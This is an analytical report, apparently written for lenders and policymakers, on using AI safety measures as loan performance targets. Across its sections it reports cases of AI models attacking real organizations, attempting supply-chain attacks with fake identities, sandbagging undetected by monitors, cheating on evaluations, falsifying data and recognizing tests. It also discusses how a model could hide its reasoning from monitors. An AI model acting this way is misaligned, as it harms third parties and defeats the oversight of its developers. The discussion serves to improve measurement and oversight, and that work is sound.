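The clearest case is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed in its framework to share such results. Anyone could see that the model card was missing. The only complication is that xAI's framework was a draft until August, so a lender would have needed to specify in advance that the draft counted.

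GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is much harder to score. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

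The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards to keep a model with this rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

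OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

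So an outsider could have read the duty but not determined whether its condition applied. In the weighted example above, missing only this duty lowers the score from 100 to 87 percent. If the pass mark were 90 percent, the whole discount would depend on how someone read a sentence in the framework. A lender could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to ask the verifier about unclear wording before a release, since a clarification published with the model comes too late.

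In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face, a popular repository for open-source AI tools. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Whether OpenAI breached its own framework is harder to establish, because the answer depends partly on how the unreleased model was rated, and OpenAI assigns the ratings. The framework requires appropriate security controls during development for a model rated High, but it requires safeguards against the risk itself during development only at the higher "Critical" rating. An adherence score could therefore in principle have stayed at 100 percent through a serious incident, which is one argument for counting incidents separately.

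The public knows about Anthropic's late tests in 2024 because Anthropic chose to report them. A loan that charged for each admitted miss would penalize such disclosure, unless the verifier would have found the miss anyway. The contract could charge less for a miss that the developer reports promptly than for one that the verifier discovers.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least 500 million dollars, according to Fortune (2026). These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and they may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

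The statute gives companies a lot of freedom over what their safety frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called it a very low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The Code specifies what the framework must contain in more detail than SB 53 does. For example, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

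This nearly rules out plain adherence as a target for a labelled loan, because a developer covered by SB 53 that follows its published framework is only doing what California law requires. The legal minimum may also rise. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further.

The extra money may not add much incentive either. The 1 million dollars a year at stake in the earlier loan example equals the maximum fine for one violation. The loan could still be useful if it led to better checking, because a verifier has to report every year, even if the attorney general doesn't open a case.

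Some commitments go beyond the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with statutes in separate compliance documents, so the policy may contain promises that SB 53 does not enforce. METR's example framework marks which passages derive from EU rules, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A lender could sort a borrower's duties the same way and keep only those that derive from neither.

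The most promising source of measures is probably Anthropic's safety roadmap, a list of dated goals that accompanies its policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this, and it reported success in October 2026.

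This goal has a date, a comparison group and a real chance of failure, which is close to what the loan rules require of a target. However, Anthropic wrote the goal and judged the result itself, and it describes its roadmap goals as public aims rather than hard commitments. A lender would need to fix the goal in the contract and have someone else do the comparison.

### Is adherence good enough to set a price?

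The percentage of its safety framework that a developer follows is a poor basis for pricing a loan. This measure favors vague commitments, and the developer can change the commitments it is measured against. The most serious commitments also tend to depend on judgments that outsiders cannot check, and the largest developers may get a perfect score by doing little more than obeying the law.

A short list of perhaps five to ten duties would work better. Each should have a date or an observable trigger, and the verifier should have access to the internal records behind it. Duties could include publishing reports on time, completing agreed tests before release and passing a security audit. Even then, a developer should not earn a discount simply for keeping its public promises. It would make more sense for a missed critical duty to cancel a discount earned on another measure. This makes adherence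 a secondary KPI by the standards of ICMA's registry.

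## Can a count of safety incidents set the price of a loan?

A count of incidents measures what a developer's models did, so it could capture an event like the attack on Hugging Face that an adherence score might miss. Some sustainability-linked loans already use the rate of injuries among the borrower's workers, so lenders have some experience with this kind of measure.

Experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's working definition includes events that caused real harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Misbehavior in a fully simulated test is better treated as a test result than as an incident.

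A lender would also need a severity scale, since a chatbot that insults a customer should count for less than an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that breaks into a company's servers. Finally, the lender would need to measure exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened.

### Incidents per what?

Airlines have a good measure of exposure in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The raw number of deaths has fallen much less because people fly much more.

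AI has no standard unit of use, like the passenger mile in transport, for turning a count of incidents into a rate. Suppose a developer has 10 incidents among 100 million users in one year and 15 among 200 million the next. The count rises by 50 percent, but the rate falls by 25 percent, from 10 to 7.5 incidents per 100 million users. The rate is a fairer measure of the developer's care, while the count is closer to the harm the public suffered. A lender that cared about both could cap the number of serious incidents and require the rate to fall.

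Users are the wrong unit for some of the worst cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation and had no customers. Hours of agent work would be a better unit, with separate figures for use by customers and by the developer. But a developer could lower this rate too without improving safety. If its agents have 10 incidents in a million hours, and it then adds another million hours of sorting documents without incident, the rate halves.

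### What the reporting rules count

A lender could avoid writing its own definition by borrowing one from the law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the statute known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of four things:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
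2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, which is a very high threshold. Its chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that also covers property damage caused by interference with a model's weights.

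New York's RAISE Act now uses the same four parts as California's reporting rule (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). A federal bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), keeps the four parts but drops the requirement of death or injury from the first and third. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, says this would cover any model that escapes its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests it. If that is right, a developer whose models escaped ten times without hurting anyone might report no incidents in California and ten under the federal bill.

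Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code accept a wider reporting duty. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers serious cybersecurity breaches, harm to health, damage to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, among other things. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. A lender could not use these deadlines as a severity scale, since a death has a later deadline than a cybersecurity breach.

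The public databases are broader still. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, without independently determining whether every factual claim is true. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

| Source of the definition | Does an event without harm count? | Deadline for the developer |
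|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if a model deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Only if a model deceives its developer | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Also if the developer loses control of a model or someone gains access to its weights | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | Near misses appear only as supporting data | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
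| AI Incident Database | Yes | None |
| OECD | Yes, but as a hazard | None |

All three American texts also require a report to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Whichever definition it chose, a lender could not look up its borrower's incident count. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish yearly totals from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the totals will be anonymized, so a lender could not tell which incidents were its borrower's. The contract would have to require the developer to send copies of its reports to the verifier.

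### One incident or several hundred?

The events of 2026 show that a count of incidents depends heavily on what is treated as one incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage. OpenAI disclosed its involvement later in July, but the detailed reports came out on August 26, 37 days after it had identified its agents as the probable attackers.

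This single attack on one company could be counted by attacks, by agents or by actions. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions. Most people would probably call it one incident. If the contract counts incidents without defining them, the developer will choose the smallest number it can defend.

California's definition may not cover the attack. Unless the attack caused injuries or enormous damage, only the fourth part of the definition could apply, and someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The federal bill would probably cover the attack as a loss of control, and the European code would probably cover it as a cyberattack.

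On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A lender could count one incident, because the breaches arose from the same kind of mistake, or three, because there were three victims. The European code lets a signatory combine several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, so counting reports could give a lower figure than counting victims.

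The evaluations dated back to April, so up to four months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. To decide how much of that delay to count against Anthropic, a lender would need to know when the company first had evidence of a breach, and that date would have to come from its internal records.

Anthropic detected an earlier case itself. NDTV Profit reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. This could count as one campaign, roughly 30 attempts or a handful of intrusions. Unlike in the two 2026 cases, people directed the attack, so the developer has less control over how often such incidents happen.

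The best unit to count is probably the root cause, so that all harm from the same failure counts as one incident, with its severity reflecting the number of victims. The verifier should decide which events share a cause. This rule needs a limit, because a developer could attribute a whole year of breaches to "inadequate testing" and report them as one incident. A failure that happens again after the developer had time to fix it should count as a new incident.

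### Better detection raises the count

The number of reported incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that someone detects. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects half of them, so it reports 10. The next year it improves both its models and its monitoring. It now has 15 incidents and detects 90 percent, so it reports 13.5 on average. Reported incidents have risen by 35 percent even though true incidents have fallen by 25 percent. If the loan's interest rate rose with the reported count, the developer would pay more despite having become safer.

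The developer could have gotten the discount by detecting a smaller share of its incidents. If it had 20 incidents and detected 30 percent of them, it would report only six.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the European Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A loan that charged for each report would work against European regulators' attempt to keep reporting free of blame.

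As with any pass mark, the incentive to cheat is largest when one more incident would push the count over the limit. If the eighth incident in a year costs the developer 1 million dollars, hiding it saves as much as California's maximum fine, which the developer pays only if the attorney general finds out and wins in court. New York's penalties go up to 3 million dollars for repeat violations, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most incidents that a loan might count fall well below the legal threshold, so no penalty would apply.

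### How much of the count is luck?

Even a perfect count is noisy when the numbers are small. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution. With a limit of seven incidents a year:

- a developer that averages ten incidents a year has seven or fewer, and passes, about 22 percent of the time;
- a developer that averages five has eight or more, and fails, about 13 percent of the time.

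So a developer with twice as many incidents as its competitor would still earn the discount in more than one year in five.

Both errors are more likely when incidents come in clusters. If each flaw caused two incidents, the first developer would pass about 27 percent of the time and the second would fail about 24 percent of the time. Pooling three years of data, with a limit of 21 incidents and no clusters, reduces both errors to about 5 percent. But the lender would then price the loan partly on the record of models that are no longer in use.

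Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to set the price of a loan. Suppose a developer has operated for five years without one. If the true rate were r per year, the chance of a clean record would be e^(−5r), which equals 5 percent when r is about 0.6. Five clean years therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.6 a year, or one catastrophe every 20 months. To lower this bound to one catastrophe every hundred years, a lender would need about 300 clean years. Even a developer with an appalling true rate of one catastrophe every 20 years has a 78 percent chance of five clean years.

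Lenders have a financial reason to worry about this risk, because Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The clean record gives lenders little information about that risk.

Weighting incidents by severity does not solve the problem. If a serious incident counts 100 times as much as a minor one, the score depends almost entirely on whether one or two serious incidents happened that year. Counting all incidents equally makes the score steadier, but it then mostly reflects minor ones.

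Near misses would provide more data, but they are also the easiest events to leave out of a report because there is no victim to complain. A lender should ask the developer to report them but never raise the loan's interest rate because of them.

### Evidence from workplace injuries

Many workplace injuries never reach the official figures, even though they should be easier to count than AI incidents. A broken arm is fairly unambiguous, and American employers have a standard rate, injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees.

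*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman and colleagues, 2006) matched the cases that Michigan employers reported to the national survey for 1999 to 2001 with other records, such as workers' compensation claims. The survey missed 61 percent of cases. The figure rose to as much as 68 percent when the researchers used the overlap between the databases to estimate how many cases were missing from all of them.

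Under-reporting matters more because some companies do it more than others. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same project. It measured each company's safety climate, or how seriously workers thought their company took safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of eligible injuries off their logs, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one.

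Suppose the careless company actually has 20 injuries per 100 workers and the careful one has 10. The careless company would log 3.8 and the careful one 5.3, so the careless company would get the cheaper loan despite having twice as many injuries.

The evidence that bonuses cause under-reporting is weaker. Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Reporting was 50 percent less common where employers disciplined workers over injuries, but they found little association between reporting and safety reward programs. For *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that had tested whether such programs affect reporting, and neither found a relationship. Several experts it interviewed still believed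 that some types of program discourage reporting.

These programs mostly offer workers modest rewards, whereas a loan would put up to a million dollars a year at stake for the company, so the results may not apply to loans. They do suggest that a lender should worry at least as much about how managers treat staff who report incidents as about the discount itself. The figures would be unreliable even if the loan had no effect on reporting, because careless companies already report the smallest share of their injuries.

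### Measuring how the developer handles incidents

Instead of paying for fewer incidents, a lender could pay for finding, disclosing and fixing them.

**Time from discovery to disclosure** rewards openness, and the developer controls it. The simplest way to game it is to leave an alert uninvestigated, which delays the "discovery". New York's rule partly addresses this, because its 72-hour clock can also start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A loan could go further by starting the clock at the first alert or outside complaint that the verifier finds in the records.

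An average disclosure time would hide the worst delays. If a developer discloses nine trivial incidents after one day each and a serious one after 100 days, its average is 10.9 days and its median is one day. The contract should therefore set a disclosure deadline for each serious incident. A developer could meet that deadline with an almost empty notice, so the contract should also require a fuller report later. The European code, for example, requires a final report 60 days after the incident is resolved.

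A labelled loan's target must go beyond the law, so notifying a regulator within the legal deadline would not qualify. Telling the public might qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the public may not be able to see the reports that California receives. A target could require the developer to publish a summary of each serious incident within 30 days, with an extension if publication would help attackers exploit a flaw the developer has not yet fixed.

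A high **share of incidents that the developer found itself** suggests good monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face would have counted against OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. But the share is easy to inflate. A developer that found eight of ten incidents scores 80 percent, and if it then logs 40 trivial ones, it scores 48 out of 50, or 96 percent. It could also raise its score by making it harder for outsiders to report problems, which would make the public less safe. The European code works against this. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must give users and other third parties clear channels for reporting incidents.

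A verifier could test detection more directly. Suppose it searches a sample of the developer's logs and finds 10 incidents, 8 of which the developer had already recorded. The developer's detection rate is then about 80 percent, and if it recorded 12 incidents in those logs, the true total is about 15. Rosenman and colleagues used the same overlap method. The method overstates detection if both parties find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so the verifier could also plant artificial incidents and see how many the developer catches. A detection rate measured this way would be a much better KPI than the self-reported share, though it requires unusually deep access.

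**Share of corrective actions completed.** After an incident, the developer lists what it will change and by when, and the verifier checks how much of the list the developer has finished. Article 73 of the EU AI Act already requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to investigate serious incidents and take corrective action. A developer could game the measure by listing easy actions. It could complete nine out of ten, such as new training sessions and updated manuals, but leave its test environment connected to the internet. The verifier should approve the list, mark the actions that address the root cause and test whether the fix works. With these conditions, the measure is useful because it is one of the few that directly reward making the next incident less likely.

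All of these measures rest on little data in a year with few incidents. If a developer has only two serious incidents, the share it disclosed on time can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If it has none, there is nothing to score, and the margin should stay where it is so that a developer gains nothing by claiming to have had no incidents.

A raw count should not set the price of a loan. The most workable alternative is to set a deadline for disclosing serious incidents and have a verifier test whether the developer detects them. Completed corrective actions could serve as a secondary KPI. A developer that conceals a serious incident should lose the whole discount, and that loss should be clearly larger than anything it could save by concealing it.

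## Can test results on the models serve as a performance measure?

Unlike a count of incidents, a test can provide evidence before any harm happens. Before a model is released, a tester can put it in a dangerous situation and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. But tests measure very different things, and a lender should not want to tie the interest rate to all of them.

### Capability, behavior and safeguards

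A capability test measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking skill. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

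A discount for a lower score would make little sense, because the same skill helps companies find flaws in their own networks, and customers pay for it. A developer could also get a low score from a model that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, can do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. A loan should therefore use capability results only to trigger stronger protections.

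A behavior test measures how often a model causes harm when it has the opportunity and nobody has asked it to. A lower rate is clearly better, and the developer can influence it through training.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusals and the filters around it withstand attempts to misuse it. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, general ways around a model's safety rules. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way to bypass every system they tested.

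Safeguards are the most natural thing to tie the interest rate to, because the developer controls them. The contract would also need to set a minimum score for answering legitimate requests. Otherwise, a filter that blocked every question about biology would score very well.

A performance measure based on attack tests would also have to fix the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that the model read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded against Astra 8.5 percent of the time and against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 27 percent of the time.

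### One model with failure rates of 29, 12 and 0.4 percent

AISI's best-known behavior test grew out of a mishap in its own testing. In July 2026, it discovered that models had acted against real people and organizations outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install.

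AISI turned the incident into a set of simulated scenarios. The model gets a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate everything the model interacts with, so it cannot reach a real system. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra through 90 of these scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and mostly used the maximum reasoning effort.

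GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its methods included creating fake identities and using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

If a loan had offered a discount for a rate below 10 percent on this test, OpenAI would have earned the discount with Sol and lost it with Astra. A safety-linked loan should work this way if Astra, the newer model, really is more dangerous.

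But OpenAI had published different figures from AISI's test earlier that month. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra carried out the behavior in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent. So a change in the instructions would have been enough to restore the discount. Both versions are valid, but the vague one tests the model's judgment and the explicit one tests its obedience, so a lender should probably set a separate target for each. And since 12 percent and 29.2 percent are both AISI results for Astra, a contract that named only "AISI's supply-chain test" would not make clear which result counts.

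None of these figures predicts how often the public would suffer an attack. AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards would likely have blocked much of the behavior. A test with the safeguards on might produce a rate near zero, but it would mostly measure the safeguards. The rate without them still matters, because developers and outside testers sometimes run models that way, and a simulated network may turn out to be connected to the real one.

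OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. One test gave models extremely hard hacking problems, along with an easier target that the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. In another test, models ran into a barrier such as a denied login. Sol tried to get around it 64 percent of the time and Astra 19 percent. The interest rate on a loan tied to these tests would have fallen with Astra's release, while the rate on one tied to AISI's test would have risen.

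Both sets of results could be right, since a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another. OpenAI cautions that a score of zero on the planted target is limited evidence about other tasks. A lender would need several behavior tests, preferably not all chosen by the borrower.

### Details that change the score

Any contract that uses a test would have to fix at least the following.

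- The version of the model. AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A lender should require tests of the version that customers use, repeated after major updates.
- The instructions and safeguards. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, Sol caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorized payments 18.8 percent of the time. This fell to 8 percent when Sol could see a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.
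- The tools and the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, quotes the nonprofit ARC Prize as saying that Astra scored 63 percent on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99 percent with another.
- The limits on time and computing power. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time to solve Zero Energy as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the runs it solved.
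- The number of runs, and whether the developer may try again after a bad result.
- The scoring rule, including the version of any AI model that does the grading.
- Who runs the test. A borrower that tests its own models can choose most of the other items on this list.

### How many runs are enough?

Even with all this settled, a failure rate is only an estimate. If a model fails in a share p of n independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

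1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose, for illustration, that Sol's 6.3 percent came from 200 runs. The margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 9.7 percent, and nobody could tell whether Sol had met a 5 percent target. The gap between the two models, 29.2 versus 6.3 percent, would be much clearer. With 200 runs each, it would be about 23 points, give or take 7.

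If the contract allowed up to 10 failures in 200 runs, a model with a true failure rate of 6.3 percent would pass 28 percent of the time, and a model with a true failure rate of 4 percent would fail 18 percent of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the best result, the first model would pass 63 percent of the time.

More runs would help. Distinguishing 6.3 percent from 5 percent takes about 1,350 independent runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy cost a median of 168 dollars each. Even at that price, 1,350 runs would cost about 227,000 dollars, less than a quarter of the 1 million dollars a year at stake in the earlier loan example.

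However, runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. If the 1,350 runs consist of 15 runs of each of 90 scenarios, and the correlation between runs of one scenario is 0.3, the standard correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 260 independent runs. If the lender cares about how the model behaves beyond those 90 scenarios, it should pay for new scenarios before repeats.

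The contract could also allow for inconclusive results. With 200 independent runs and a 5 percent target, four or fewer failures show with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below the target, and 16 or more show that it is above. The margin could fall in the first case, rise in the second and otherwise stay the same. Sol's failure rate of 6.3 percent, or about 13 failures in 200 runs, would leave the margin unchanged, while Astra's 29.2 percent, or about 58 failures, would raise it.

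### When a model cheats

A disputed scoring rule can change a test result much more than sampling error can. Running the test more times reduces sampling error but doesn't settle which scoring rule is right.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

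| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these three measurements robust. Suppose a loan required stricter security once a model's horizon passed 40 hours. The requirement would not apply under METR's usual rule, but it would under the other two. The usual rule also counts every task on which the model cheats as a failure, so a model that cheats more looks less capable, and its developer can avoid the cost of the extra security.

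For a trigger, a lender could require the tester to report the estimates under all three rules and then apply the strictest. It could treat the cheating rate as a behavior result. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem is not limited to METR's tasks.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

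Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra for three days in six simulated environments. OpenAI reports that in one of them, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, at the maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples. At the next setting down it did so in 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's high awareness of being evaluated and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

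A model's ability to recognize tests could distort a loan tied to the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5 percent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 80 percent of the tests, it misbehaves in only 2 percent. The developer would earn a discount for a model that was no safer.

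Test results can also exaggerate the danger. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified its flaws. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was simulated, the 29.2 percent figure would be misleadingly high. AISI did not know how much this affected the results, but noted that in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

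A tester could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but this only deals with suspicion that the model writes down. OpenAI tried something similar when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious misbehavior flags than Sol, and about 57 percent fewer once OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced suspicion. That result is reassuring, but Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes. When told to follow rules about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases of comparable length, against 16.1 percent for Sol.

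Discarding runs in which the model voices suspicion would also give the developer a reason to train it not to, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from training against the chain of thought, and warns that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A loan whose interest rate fell as visible faults became rarer would reward the pattern METR warns about.

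More realistic tests should help. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and says that models consider the possibility of a test substantially less often there than in the open-source tool on which the simulation is based. AISI also checks whether models can tell the simulation from its own real coding work. But realism is difficult to maintain. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a closed environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's precautions.

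### Five-year loans and short-lived tests

Evaluators published results on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between spring and December 2026. At that pace, one developer would release more than 20 models during a five-year loan.

Many tests do not last nearly that long. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved past the end of 2026, but two models had solved it by December 1. The Decoder reports that every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February. OpenAI introduced a set of automated attacks with GPT-5.6, and Astra already resists 99.99 percent of those that test whether users can override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI has retired two older tests of the same kind because they had become too easy. Once a test is this easy, the borrower gets its discount every year without having to improve safety.

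Other tests turn out to have faults. A mistake in Zero Energy's router let models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI configured HealthBench, a test of medical advice, wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them. Neither fault makes the results useless, but a loan contract would need a procedure for correcting an interest rate that had already changed because of a faulty result.

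Safeguard tests with human attackers should go out of date more slowly, because the attackers can adapt to each new defense, but the tests' difficulty still changes over time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a tool cut the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten hours to one, the developer's result would fall by 90 percent even though its safeguards had not changed. The public would be less safe, but the bond market's advice to choose KPIs within management's control would be a reason not to charge the developer more.

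### Secret tests, later tests and relative scores

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train for them. OpenAI uses a mild form of this in its jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. A lender could ask for separate scores on the two halves, since a large gap would suggest that the developer had trained for the familiar attacks. But the questions may stay secret for only one test. The developer normally runs the model on its own servers, so its logs could contain every question afterwards, and the tester would have to retire the questions or run the model somewhere else. Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

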